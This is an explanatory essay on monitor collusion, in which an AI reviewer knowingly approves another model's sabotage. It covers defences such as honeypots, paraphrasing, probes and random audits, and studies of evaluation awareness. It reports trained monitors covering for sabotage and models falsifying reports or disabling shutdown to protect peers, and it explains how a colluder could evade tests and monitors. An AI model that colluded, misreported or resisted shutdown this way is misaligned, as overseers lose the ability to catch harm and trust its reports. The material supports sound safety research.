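# Why defences against monitor collusion may weaken as AI models grow more capable

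## Monitor collusion and the defences against it

Companies that use an AI model to write software often have a second AI model review each change before it goes into use. Suppose the first model is asked for a password-reset page and writes one that works but leaves a flaw that would let an outsider take over any account. The reviewer, a second instance of the same model, understands what the flaw allows but covers for the first by reporting that the code looks fine, and the change goes through.

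The policy is the model that does the work, and the monitor is the model that reads the policy's output and reports whether it looks harmful. A copy monitor is a separate instance of the same model as the policy. The failure in the example is called monitor collusion. Many of the defences against it depend on models still being unreliable at something, such as recognising a staged test or hiding a message in ordinary prose. It is far from settled whether these defences would work against a model that does these things well.

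### Why developers want a capable monitor

A developer could choose a much simpler monitor, such as a set of fixed rules, which takes little compute, or an older, weaker model, which is probably too limited to scheme. But as Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues explain in *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026), a sufficiently capable policy can act in ways that a weak monitor cannot evaluate. For example, such a monitor may not be able to tell a flaw in an encryption routine from ordinary arithmetic. Using a copy of the policy as the monitor closes this gap in skill, because the copy has the knowledge the policy used to write the flaw.

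*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, argues that if progress continues, safety schemes must improve about as fast as the systems they are meant to keep safe. It also notes that schemes in which one AI system checks another tend to depend on the two having different objectives. A copy monitor matches the policy's skill because it has the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves). But if training has left the policy with an aim that its developers did not intend, the monitor very likely has that aim too.

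Such arrangements are already in use. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues note in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that coding agents review their own pull requests, which are proposals to change shared code. Rivera and colleagues point to automated audits in which the auditor and the audited model come from the same family.

### What counts as collusion, and what only looks like it

In economics and law, collusion generally means secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues apply the term broadly to AI, using it for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues suspect that this distinction may break down for AI agents, whose communication can look very different from that of humans. Their definition also includes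 cases with no discernible intent, such as when German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Rivera and colleagues, following a 2024 essay by Buck Shlegeris, define monitor collusion narrowly, as recognising that the policy has misbehaved and still reporting the work as acceptable, which lets the misbehaviour escape oversight. A monitor that never noticed the misbehaviour has not colluded, however bad the result. The monitor and the policy also don't need to communicate to collude.

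Rivera and colleagues' measurements show how much the collusion rate depends on the word "recognising". They showed monitors a policy's advice on safety research, some of which would have undermined the research, and asked whether it was sabotage. Two ordinary models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71–79% of the sabotaged items. When the researchers counted only the approvals in which the monitor's written reasoning identified the sabotage, the rate dropped to 12–14%. Most of the other approvals were simply misses on difficult items. Versions of the same models that the researchers had trained to collude reached 94–100% under the strict count. In one transcript, such a monitor writes "This is sabotage", decides to cover for it, and answers that there is none. The researchers acknowledge that if a monitor stopped writing down what it recognises, the strict count would miss it even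 though it approved as much sabotage as before.

Shared error is the problem most likely to be mistaken for collusion. The policy and monitor fail in the same place because they have the same blind spot, with no intent to cover anything up. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents with the same training might not fail independently, and even unrelated models have some errors in common. Suppose the policy accidentally overlooks leap years when writing code, and the monitor, a copy of the policy, overlooks them too. To tell this from collusion, a tester could tell the monitor that an unknown human wrote the code and that it contains a mistake, then ask the monitor to find it. A monitor with the blind spot will still miss the mistake, while a colluding monitor no longer has a reason to hide it, unless it suspects the purpose of the question. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because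 honesty training will not fix a blind spot.

Monitors can also be lenient towards their own work without planning to be. Earlier research reviewed by Khullar and colleagues found that models favour text in their own style, apparently because they give higher scores to text they find predictable. Khullar and colleagues isolated a related effect by keeping the text the same and changing only how it was presented to the monitor. They had models write code patches and then rate them, either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up to the turn in which the model had written the patch. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working from broken patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the next turn and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. In another setting, the follow-up format made a monitor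 five times as likely to approve a patch that carried out a malicious instruction hidden in the source files.

Telling the model that it had written the code did not by itself make it more lenient. This is hard to reconcile with a monitor deliberately protecting its own kind, and Khullar and colleagues think their effect is unlikely to have the same causes as collusion between scheming models. Presenting the same patch in a fresh conversation can help tell the two apart, because this leniency largely disappears there, while deliberate collusion may persist.

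Finally, a monitor may approve bad work because the model under review has manipulated it, rather than because it is colluding. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a small model that had read about manipulating AI judges tried to do so, unprompted, in 4% of cases when it believed another model would score its film reviews, and never when it expected a human to score them. The judge had nothing to hide and gained nothing. A tester who suspects that a monitor was fooled can remove the manipulative passage and rerun the review. A fooled monitor should then judge properly, while a colluding one would still approve the work.

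### What a successful collusion needs

The cover-up of the password flaw could work only if the monitor was willing to cover for the policy, recognised the occasion as real rather than staged, and knew what the policy wanted hidden. The monitor's approval also had to go unnoticed afterwards.

Willingness sounds like a state of mind, but it need be no more than a tendency that training has left behind. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, give a short argument for how it could arise. They split an agent's objective J into a main goal g, such as the return on a portfolio, and side conditions h, such as a ban on fraud, so that J = g + h. Write f for ordinary behaviour, c for open collusion and s for secret collusion. Suppose that collusion helps with the main goal whether or not it is secret, and that only open collusion draws a penalty:

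g(s) = g(c) > g(f)

h(s) = h(f) > h(c)

Adding the two lines gives J(s) > J(f) and J(s) > J(c), so secret collusion beats both alternatives. Motwani and colleagues also rank ordinary behaviour above open collusion, which follows only if the penalty is larger than the gain. A badly specified objective is enough for the argument to hold, even without an intent to deceive.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists among the conditions for stable collusion that members can detect cheating by one another and credibly punish it. Human cartels need both to stay together. Two copies of one model with the same aim might need neither detection nor punishment, because neither copy has a separate profit to gain by cheating.

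A monitor that covers for staged misbehaviour reveals that it is colluding. A careful colluder would therefore report honestly on anything that might be a test and cover for misbehaviour only in real use. This requires evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from real use. There are signs that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks humans are watching. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments, led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, in which a model grading other models sometimes marked accurately when it thought humans were monitoring it and fudged the scores when it thought they were not.

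A colluding monitor has to pick out the few faults it is meant to conceal. Most of the faults it reviews are unintentional mistakes, and if it approved them all, it would soon look useless. The policy could mark the faults to conceal using steganography, a message hidden in ordinary-looking text, but the policy and monitor must already share a code. Motwani and colleagues observe that agents may be able to settle on one without communicating, by each reasoning their way to an option that stands out to both.

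A policy and its monitor may be able to settle on the same plan without exchanging messages, which is called tacit coordination. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and identical weights are about as strong a common cause as possible. A monitor that shares the policy's weights may correctly work out what to cover up by asking itself what it would have wanted covered up had it been the author. The colluding monitors that Rivera and colleagues built needed no signal from the policy, but they are weaker evidence of tacit coordination than they might seem, because training had already taught them what to cover up.

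A colluding monitor must also avoid detection afterwards. A false approval leaves a written explanation, a pattern of internal activity from when the monitor produced it, and the flawed work, which a human may inspect later or which may cause visible harm. The monitor that wrote "This is sabotage" before approving would be caught by anyone who read what it wrote. In the terms of Motwani's argument, the need to avoid later detection separates secret collusion from open collusion, and so determines whether colluding is worthwhile.

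### Six defences

Because a collusion has to meet all these needs at once, a defence can work by denying a single one.

- Planted test cases, also called honeypots, are staged misbehaviours that developers put before a monitor to see whether it reports them. As long as the monitor cannot tell staged from real, it has no safe occasion on which to cover.

- In a rewriting defence, another model rephrases the policy's output before the monitor sees it, so that hidden signals disappear. The monitor then has to work out for itself what the policy wants covered. Motwani and colleagues already judge paraphrasing insufficient against hidden messages, since some choice of meaning remains after the wording has changed.

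- A different or weaker model can take the copy's place. That makes willingness less likely, because the monitor may not have the policy's aims, and it removes some of the common ground from which a copy could guess what to cover. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion tends to get harder as the parties differ more in capabilities, knowledge, situation and role. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, still lists the effect of similarity between agents among the questions on which it wants theory and experiments.

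- Developers can read the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before answering, and can train activation probes, simple classifiers that look for a state such as deception in a model's internal activity. Both aim to stop a false approval from escaping notice.

- Incentives work on willingness by making an honest report worth more to the monitor than a cover-up. The model here is competition law, where the first cartel member to confess goes free. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar race to report for AI agents.

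- Honesty training works on willingness too, but changes the monitor's dispositions instead of its pay-offs. Rivera and colleagues retrained colluding monitors on 300 honest reviews of one kind of misbehaviour. With three of the four training methods they tried, collusion over four other kinds fell from 91% to between 14% and 20%.

### What researchers have observed so far

Researchers have studied deliberate collusion by monitors mostly in models they had instructed or trained to collude, because nobody can measure a defence against a behaviour that never occurs, and a researcher who has built the collusion knows where to look for it. However, this collusion may differ from collusion that arises without such instruction or training. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the dispositions they trained in may be shallower than naturally arising ones. They also acknowledge that five kinds of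 collusion in one set of weights, under one model identity, may be easier to correct together than five that arose separately.

Testing probes on instructed collusion can also give misleading results. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), the best probe distinguished agents that colluded from agents that refused the same instruction with an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the probe no longer had access to the instruction. The probe had mostly learned to detect the order to collude, which a real colluding monitor would not have received.

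The one partial exception comes from the Berkeley experiments. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done properly, and told them only about their past interactions with that model. In one task, the model scored a peer's answers against a benchmark that the peer was bound to fail. Nobody asked it to protect the peer. All eight models tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, protected their peers in some way, such as by introducing errors into their reports or disabling the shutdown process, at rates of up to 99%.

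A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in five models but not its size. Its results also make the effect look less like solidarity among AIs, because in the four models compared, the graders did about as much for a human employee who might lose a job as for an AI peer that might cease to exist.

A grader that knowingly inflates a score is similar to a monitor that knowingly approves a flaw. However, these graders mostly concealed poor performance rather than a planted danger, and they did so to spare a peer, not to further a shared plan. The experiments therefore show that a model can give a false report on another model without being told to, which is one part of monitor collusion, but not whether a monitor would do so to conceal sabotage.

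In the replication, protection of peers tended to fall, though unevenly, as models in the Qwen3.5 family grew from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. What this implies for stronger monitors depends on the cause, and the replicators offer several possible reasons. Smaller models may generalise their safety training less well, in which case the trend is good news. Or they may have weaker evaluation awareness, in which case the larger models behaved better partly because they could tell they were being tested.

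## The argument that defences weaken as ability grows

If the larger Qwen models behaved better partly because they noticed the test, such measurements will become less informative as models get better at spotting tests. A similar worry applies to most defences against monitor collusion. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Each defence works because the models lack some ability, such as recognising a planted test case.
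2. That ability rises with general capability, meaning a model's overall level of skill across many tasks.
3. The defence does not improve as fast, or does so only at a cost that developers will not bear.

Therefore each defence fails at some level of capability.

Several researchers have published versions of this argument. In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested a defence in which an older model, GPT-3.5, rephrased text from GPT-4. The rewriter has to be too weak to read a hidden message, since otherwise it could carry the message over into its own version. The defence removed nearly all the hidden information in their experiments, but they warned that the best production model may one day be far more capable than the best model that cannot hide messages. A rewriter that much weaker might damage the text too much for the defence to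 be worth using.

Idowu and colleagues describe an arms race between detection algorithms and colluding agents. Agents that learn which patterns of behaviour are penalised may learn to evade the detectors. Dung and Mai (2025) make the most general version of the argument in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, where they list several ways a safety technique can fail, one of which is that it works only up to some level of capability. They judged this failure at least plausible for five of the seven techniques they examined. Their analysis is theoretical and does not cover monitoring, so it supports the general pattern more than any claim about monitors.

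Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, take no side. They report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, but conclude that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether and how today's abilities and propensities would scale up to loss of control. Their section on loss of control does not discuss monitor collusion, which is a narrower subject.

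### Do all the defences depend on a missing ability?

A developer could have a human expert recheck a random 5% of the monitor's approvals. However capable the monitor is, it cannot predict a fair random draw that it never sees. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits because agents may otherwise behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Defences that work on motives are another exception to the first premise. If a monitor has no inclination to cover for the policy, the defence does not depend on the monitor lacking any ability, and extra ability makes it a better monitor.

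Both exceptions are real, but these defences still depend on the expert's ability to find hidden flaws. Suppose she finds the flaw in 80% of the bad approvals that she re-checks. Each cover-up then has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of discovery, and the chance that 50 cover-ups all go undiscovered is 0.96^50, or about 13%. A more capable policy cannot influence which approvals she re-checks, but it can write flaws that are harder to find. If she finds only 10% of the flaws in the bad approvals she re-checks, the chance that all 50 go undiscovered rises to 78%. If the policy needs only one flaw to get through, it has a 96% chance of success even at the 80% detection rate.

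Honesty training also depends on other defences. The retraining that Rivera and colleagues tested can start only after another defence has helped developers catch the monitor colluding. Developers must then check whether the retraining worked, and Dung and Mai separately warn that a sufficiently capable model may pretend to share human goals. Developers may therefore have weaker grounds for believing that a more capable monitor is honest, even though greater ability does not make an honest monitor dishonest.

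So the first premise is too strong. A more defensible version is that almost every defence depends on the models lacking some ability, sometimes only at the step where the developer confirms that the defence works.

### Do these abilities rise with general capability?

Progress in AI is uneven. Bengio and colleagues call it "jagged" because, at the start of 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image. Similarly, a model could become much better at programming without becoming much better at hiding messages. The rewriting defence would then keep working for longer than the model's general capability suggests.

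An ability may also level off before it is strong enough to defeat the defence. If a planted test case is an exact copy of a case from real use, no monitor, however skilled, can find a difference in the text.

Researchers also disagree about how good the evidence is. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that graded the validity of published experiments, describes situational awareness, the broader ability that includes evaluation awareness, as "highly contested". The review calls for experiments that resemble real use more closely, keep test material out of the training data and define their terms more precisely. But it attributes the weak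 ratings to immature evaluation methods and warns against reading them as a sign of low risk. The weak ratings are therefore a reason to doubt the size of the measured effects, but much less a reason to expect the ability to stay low.

To avoid being caught, a colluding monitor must also recognise tests reliably. Suppose it faces 20 planted tests and covers for the policy whenever it takes a case to be real. If it recognises each test with 90% probability, it gets through all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9^20). With 99% probability, it gets through 82% of the time. The defence goes from usually working to usually failing after an improvement of nine percentage points, which might attract little attention on a benchmark.

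This calculation overstates the defence's strength for two reasons. It assumes that the monitor's mistakes on different tests are independent, but tests from one developer may all share the same giveaway. It also omits the careful colluder, which reports honestly whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested. Poor evaluation awareness would make such a monitor collude rarely without exposing it.

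Over several generations of models, the second premise looks likely to hold for evaluation awareness and plausible for the other abilities. But a developer cannot use it to predict which defence will fail first, or at what level of general capability.

### Do defenders fall behind?

Developers also benefit from better models, which can write more realistic planted tests or read more of a monitor's reasoning than human staff could. Defences have improved against at least one related threat, prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads. Bengio and colleagues present developers' own figures showing that the success rate of these attacks fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, although it remained relatively high.

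Defenders may also be able to act last. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a developer would train the rewriter after the production model's weights are final, so the rewriter can adapt to the production model, which can no longer adapt in response.

Prompt injection is an imperfect comparison, though, because there the model is on the defender's side and every improvement in it helps the defence. With monitor collusion, the developer is defending against the model itself and cannot simply use the newest model for the work. A copy of the monitor might write planted tests that the monitor would recognise, and a highly capable rewriter might preserve the hidden message. The developer has to give these jobs to models it has reason to trust, and it can trust the rewriter because that model is not very capable.

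The advantage of moving last also ends when the developer trains the next model. Bengio and colleagues note that monitoring can become unreliable if developers optimise a system using a monitor's scores. The model then learns to score well, which is easier than learning to behave well. Much of the arms race that Idowu and colleagues describe would come from this feedback rather than from greater ability. A developer could slow the race by keeping the detectors' results out of training, even as its models grew more capable.

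Some defences could keep up with growing ability, but developers would have to give up too much to use them. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what is given up to make a system safe, which is often performance. Their extreme example is a proposal to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the proposal because more capable systems are so useful.

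The rewriting defence was fairly cheap at first. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's output in October 2023 added about 5% to the price and 50% to the waiting time. As models grow more capable, damage to the work is more likely to increase than price or delay. For example, a rewriter that does not fully understand a large program cannot tell whether two steps can safely be swapped, so it must either keep their order, along with anything hidden in it, or risk breaking the program.

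### What each defence rests on

The third premise is much more convincing for some defences than for others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, sorts its controls by purpose. Restricting agents to structured messages counts as prevention, reading their reasoning and internal activity as recovery, and honeypot evaluations as assurance. These categories are useful for planning a deployment, but asking what must stay true for a defence to work is more useful for predicting how long it will last.

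| What the defence rests on | Defences | What the argument predicts |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute limit of ability | Reading the chain of thought; activation probes | Failure once the model gains the ability, possibly unnoticed |
| A gap between two models | Planted test cases; the rewriting defence; a weaker checker | Failure if production models pull too far ahead of the models the defender can use |
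| Withheld information | Random choice of what to re-check and when to plant a test | No weakening from ability alone while the information stays secret |
| The model's motives | Incentives; honesty training; a different model of similar strength | No direct weakening, but more difficulty in confirming the motives |

Reading the chain of thought works as long as the monitor needs to write out a cover-up in order to plan it, and a probe works as long as the monitor cannot adjust its internal activity to look innocent. The developer may not notice when a model gains the ability to evade either defence, because a monitor that hides its plan in either way looks the same as one that has no plan.

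Dung and Mai are more optimistic about a technique, related to probes, that finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. They expect it to work at any level of performance, though they say a model that became deceptive early in training might trick it. If they are right, activation probes may depend less on an absolute limit than the table suggests.

The argument is strongest against the rewriting defence and the weaker checker (a less capable model used as the monitor). Both depend on a model that is not capable enough to hide messages or to scheme. The most capable model that meets this condition stays at roughly the same level from year to year while production models advance, so the gap between them widens. With planted tests, both sides can advance, and the defence lasts if the people and models that write the tests improve as fast as the monitors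 that try to recognise them.

A different model of similar strength can help as a monitor because it is unlike the policy, so it does not need to be worse at anything. This advantage would shrink if models from different developers became more alike. Bengio and colleagues report signs that separately developed systems process information in similar ways.

None of the six defences relies on withheld information alone, but developers can add some to almost any of them, for example by planting tests at random moments or keeping secret which approvals a human will re-check. The main threat is that the withheld information leaks. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents with access to their own behavioural logs, or with enough repeated interactions, may be able to infer the rules used to monitor them.

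Incentives depend on motives and on the developer's ability to tell true reports from false ones. Idowu and colleagues point out that if an AI agent reports collusion and its evidence is an opaque internal representation, a human investigator may have no practical way to verify it. A more capable monitor could give better evidence or make up a more convincing false report, so greater ability could help or harm this defence.

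### Why one ability can undo several defences

A developer who accepts that each defence will weaken might use several at once. This works extremely well if the defences fail independently. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but it is still 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, because the nine extra techniques then give no added protection.

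Real defences fall between these extremes, and evaluation awareness is an obvious source of correlation. A monitor that can tell a test from real use can pass the planted tests and give honest reports whenever the developer checks whether honesty training has worked. A probe trained on staged examples may also be less reliable in real use, because the monitor's internal activity may differ when it detects that an example is staged.

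Skill at tacit coordination similarly affects more than one defence. A monitor with this skill does not need a hidden message to collude, so the rewriting defence has nothing to remove. With enough skill, the monitor might also guess the plans of a policy that is not a copy of itself.

Even a small shared cause can outweigh everything else. Suppose that three independent checks each miss 10% of cover-ups. All three then miss the same one with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that in 5% of cases one shared cause, such as the monitor recognising that nobody is testing it, defeats all three checks, and that they remain independent in the other 95%. The joint miss rate becomes

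0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1%, which is 51 times as high as before. Making each check twice as good, so that it misses 5% instead of 10%, brings the total down only to 5.0%. Adding seven more checks with the same weakness has about the same effect. Halving the shared cause to 2.5% of cases, by contrast, cuts the joint miss rate to 2.6%.

Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the problem. Each would miss 14.5% of cover-ups (the shared 5% plus a tenth of the rest), and a developer who assumed the checks failed independently would multiply the three rates and expect a joint miss rate of 0.3%. If the shared cause is evaluation awareness, the estimate would be even further off, because that cause operates only in real use. Each check would miss the original 10% in tests, suggesting a joint miss rate of 0.1%.

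Growing ability can raise the joint miss rate by making the shared cause more common. If better evaluation awareness raises that cause's share from 5% of cases to 20%, the joint miss rate rises to about 20%, even if none of the checks has become worse in any other way.

Dung and Mai conclude that a technique can be more valuable than a more reliable one if its failures are less correlated with those of the techniques already in use. For example, Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that AI monitors that approve payments tended to approve the same fraud if they relied on the same source of evidence, and that separate sources limited the damage. This favours combining defences that depend on different things to counter monitor collusion. Random re-checks by human experts and a chain-of-thought reader are unlikely to fail for the same reason, but planted tests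 and a probe trained on staged examples might.

### Ability and propensity

All three premises concern ability, which is what a model can do if it tries. Propensity is how often it does so when left to itself. Bengio and colleagues separate the two in their analysis of loss of control and add a third condition, that people deploy the system where it has the access and opportunity to cause harm. The password flaw met the third condition because the company deployed the change without further review.

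Because harm needs all three, it can become rarer even as the defences weaken. Suppose a monitor is willing to cover for 1 in 100 planted flaws, and the defences fail to stop it 10% of the time. Collusion then lets through 1 planted flaw in 1,000. If a later model is willing to cover for only 1 in 10,000, but the defences fail against it 90% of the time, the figure drops to about 1 in 11,000.

It is unclear whether propensity falls as models improve. The trend among the Qwen models suggests that it may, but Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit unwanted behaviours that their training mistakenly rewards. Neither result is about monitors that cover for sabotage.

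Developers also have to measure propensity, mostly with tests, which a colluding monitor may recognise. A low measured propensity is therefore less reliable when the model is better at telling that it is being tested.

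## How well models tell a test from real use

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how people use it and what circumstances it is in. Evaluation awareness is the part of this knowledge that concerns whether the current input is a test or real use. A colluding monitor needs it to get past planted test cases.

### Registering a test, mentioning it and acting on it

When a developer plants a flawed patch to test a monitor, the monitor's internal activity may differ from its activity on real patches. The monitor may also write in its reasoning that the patch looks staged, or report a flaw that it would have concealed in real use. Researchers study all three as evaluation awareness, but a model can register the difference internally without mentioning it, let alone acting on it.

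Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal activity with written output in six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In all six, the internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary conversations to some degree, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions contained no sign of awareness. The correlation between the strength of the internal signal and mentions of being tested stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction in the internal activity would give. A weak correlation is partly to be expected because the models mentioned being tested so rarely. The two are still connected, because artificially strengthening the internal signal could make models mention being tested more often.

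It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they notice a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of how far models comply with requests when they think they are being observed and when they do not. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. Anthropic described hints of evaluation awareness with "only modest behavioral effects" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), the report it published with the model.

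Anthropic suppressed the internal signal in the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 to see what would change. The model then cooperated modestly more often with harmful instructions and misuse, while other tests showed little effect, according to a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse.

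*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites less reassuring results from tests for scheming, where preventing a model from reasoning about the test could make it act covertly more often. A small average effect would also do little to rule out collusion, because a colluding monitor has to change its behaviour only on the few occasions that matter.

### How to read an AUROC

Many of the figures in this field are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If a classifier gives higher scores to inputs that look more like tests, its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real input, with ties counted as half.

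For example, suppose three tests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real inputs score 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing each test with each real input gives six pairs. The test scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between "test" and "real", or on how common tests are. When researchers ask a model whether an input is a test, the question itself may raise the model's scores for all inputs. If the scores all rise equally, their order stays the same and so does the AUROC.

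A classifier with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the two groups as well as one with an AUROC of 0.8, but its scores are the wrong way round. An AUROC below 0.5 can therefore still be informative, which matters when comparing the studies of model size.

### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for an internal signal that separates tests from real use in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which are directions in a model's internal activity. They found each direction by pairing 203 questions, such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, with the answers yes and no, and averaging the difference in activity between the two answers. They then scored 400 other prompts, half from tests and half from real use, by how far the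 model's activity lay along that direction. They repeated this at every layer, or stage of computation, in each model and kept the layer whose AUROC was farthest from 0.5.

The distance from 0.5 grew with model size according to a power law, so each doubling of size multiplies the distance by about the same factor. Chaudhary and colleagues present the law as a way to forecast the awareness of larger models, but it cannot hold indefinitely because the distance can never exceed 0.5.

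The choice of models is a more serious weakness. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen 2.5 family out of the main analysis. In those models the signal did not grow with size, and it peaked in different layers. They justified the exclusion with earlier evidence that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training, but it also removed the family that contradicted the scaling law. For the four remaining families, the paper lists only ten models: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. The count of 15 therefore probably includes Qwen models. The largest Gemma model was also an outlier, with its strongest signal in almost the same place as a large Qwen model's.

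In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. Manek also asked each model whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test, a question that guessing would answer correctly 50% of the time.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
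|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

With 400 prompts, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models means little. The decline in Gemma 2, from 0.756 to 0.586, is far too large to be due to chance, and the direct answers show the same decline. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model had the strongest internal signal but did no better than guessing when asked. 40% of its answers were unusable.

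Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, no model came close to reproducing the rest, and all of them predicted the prompts less accurately than similar text. This rules out simple memorisation as the explanation for Qwen's results, but Manek acknowledges that the models may have been trained on a lot of text about AI evaluation in general.

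In a third study, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why, then had a larger model sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations cited surface features, such as multiple-choice formatting or obviously invented names. In the two largest models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, the share fell to 60–66%. In about 35% of their explanations, these two models instead inferred the prompt's purpose or recognised a known benchmark. Singh and Chaudhary caution that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

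### What the disagreement turns on

The 2025 and June 2026 studies agree that Qwen 2.5 does not follow the power law, but disagree about whether it is a contaminated exception or a counterexample. Manek has the better case, having tested for contamination on the prompts in question. Qwen is the only model the two studies share. The signal may strengthen with size in Gemma 3 and weaken in Gemma 2, in which case something in the training matters more than size.

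Chaudhary and colleagues score probes by how far the AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, while Manek reports the highest AUROC. In Singh and Chaudhary's probes of Phi-3 Medium, the highest AUROC at any layer was 0.73 and the lowest was 0.22. The model's distance from chance is therefore 0.28 by Chaudhary and colleagues' method and 0.23 by Manek's. Differences of this size could change the shape of a trend.

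Part of the dispute is about what a probe measures. A probe finds information that a simple classifier can read from the model's activity, whether or not the model uses it. The Qwen models with the strongest probe signals did slightly worse than guessing when asked to tell a test from real use. Singh and Chaudhary found that larger models also rely on different clues from smaller ones. If so, a probe built from one kind of prompt may stop detecting an ability that is changing rather than shrinking.

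Training also affects how well a model can tell a test from real use. Heidari and colleagues followed two sizes of the Olmo 3 model through successive stages of training. The internal signal was already present after the first stage, when a model learns to predict text. It became considerably stronger after training on examples of good answers, then stayed about the same. Each model's number of parameters stayed fixed throughout. Size is therefore a poor guide to how aware the next model will be, so developers have to measure its awareness.

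### Frontier models

The largest model in any of these studies has 70 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot probe the internal activity of the leading commercial models, but they can read those models' reasoning or ask them to classify transcripts.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well for one model can work badly for another. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest: 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4.

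Anthropic's improvement, from 0.76 to 0.89, partly reflects size, since it starts from the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Google's improvement is better evidence of a change between generations, because it starts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model in the same line, which scored 0.76. The evidence that awareness rises from one generation to the next is therefore better than the evidence that it rises with size, and the argument that defences weaken depends on the rise between generations.

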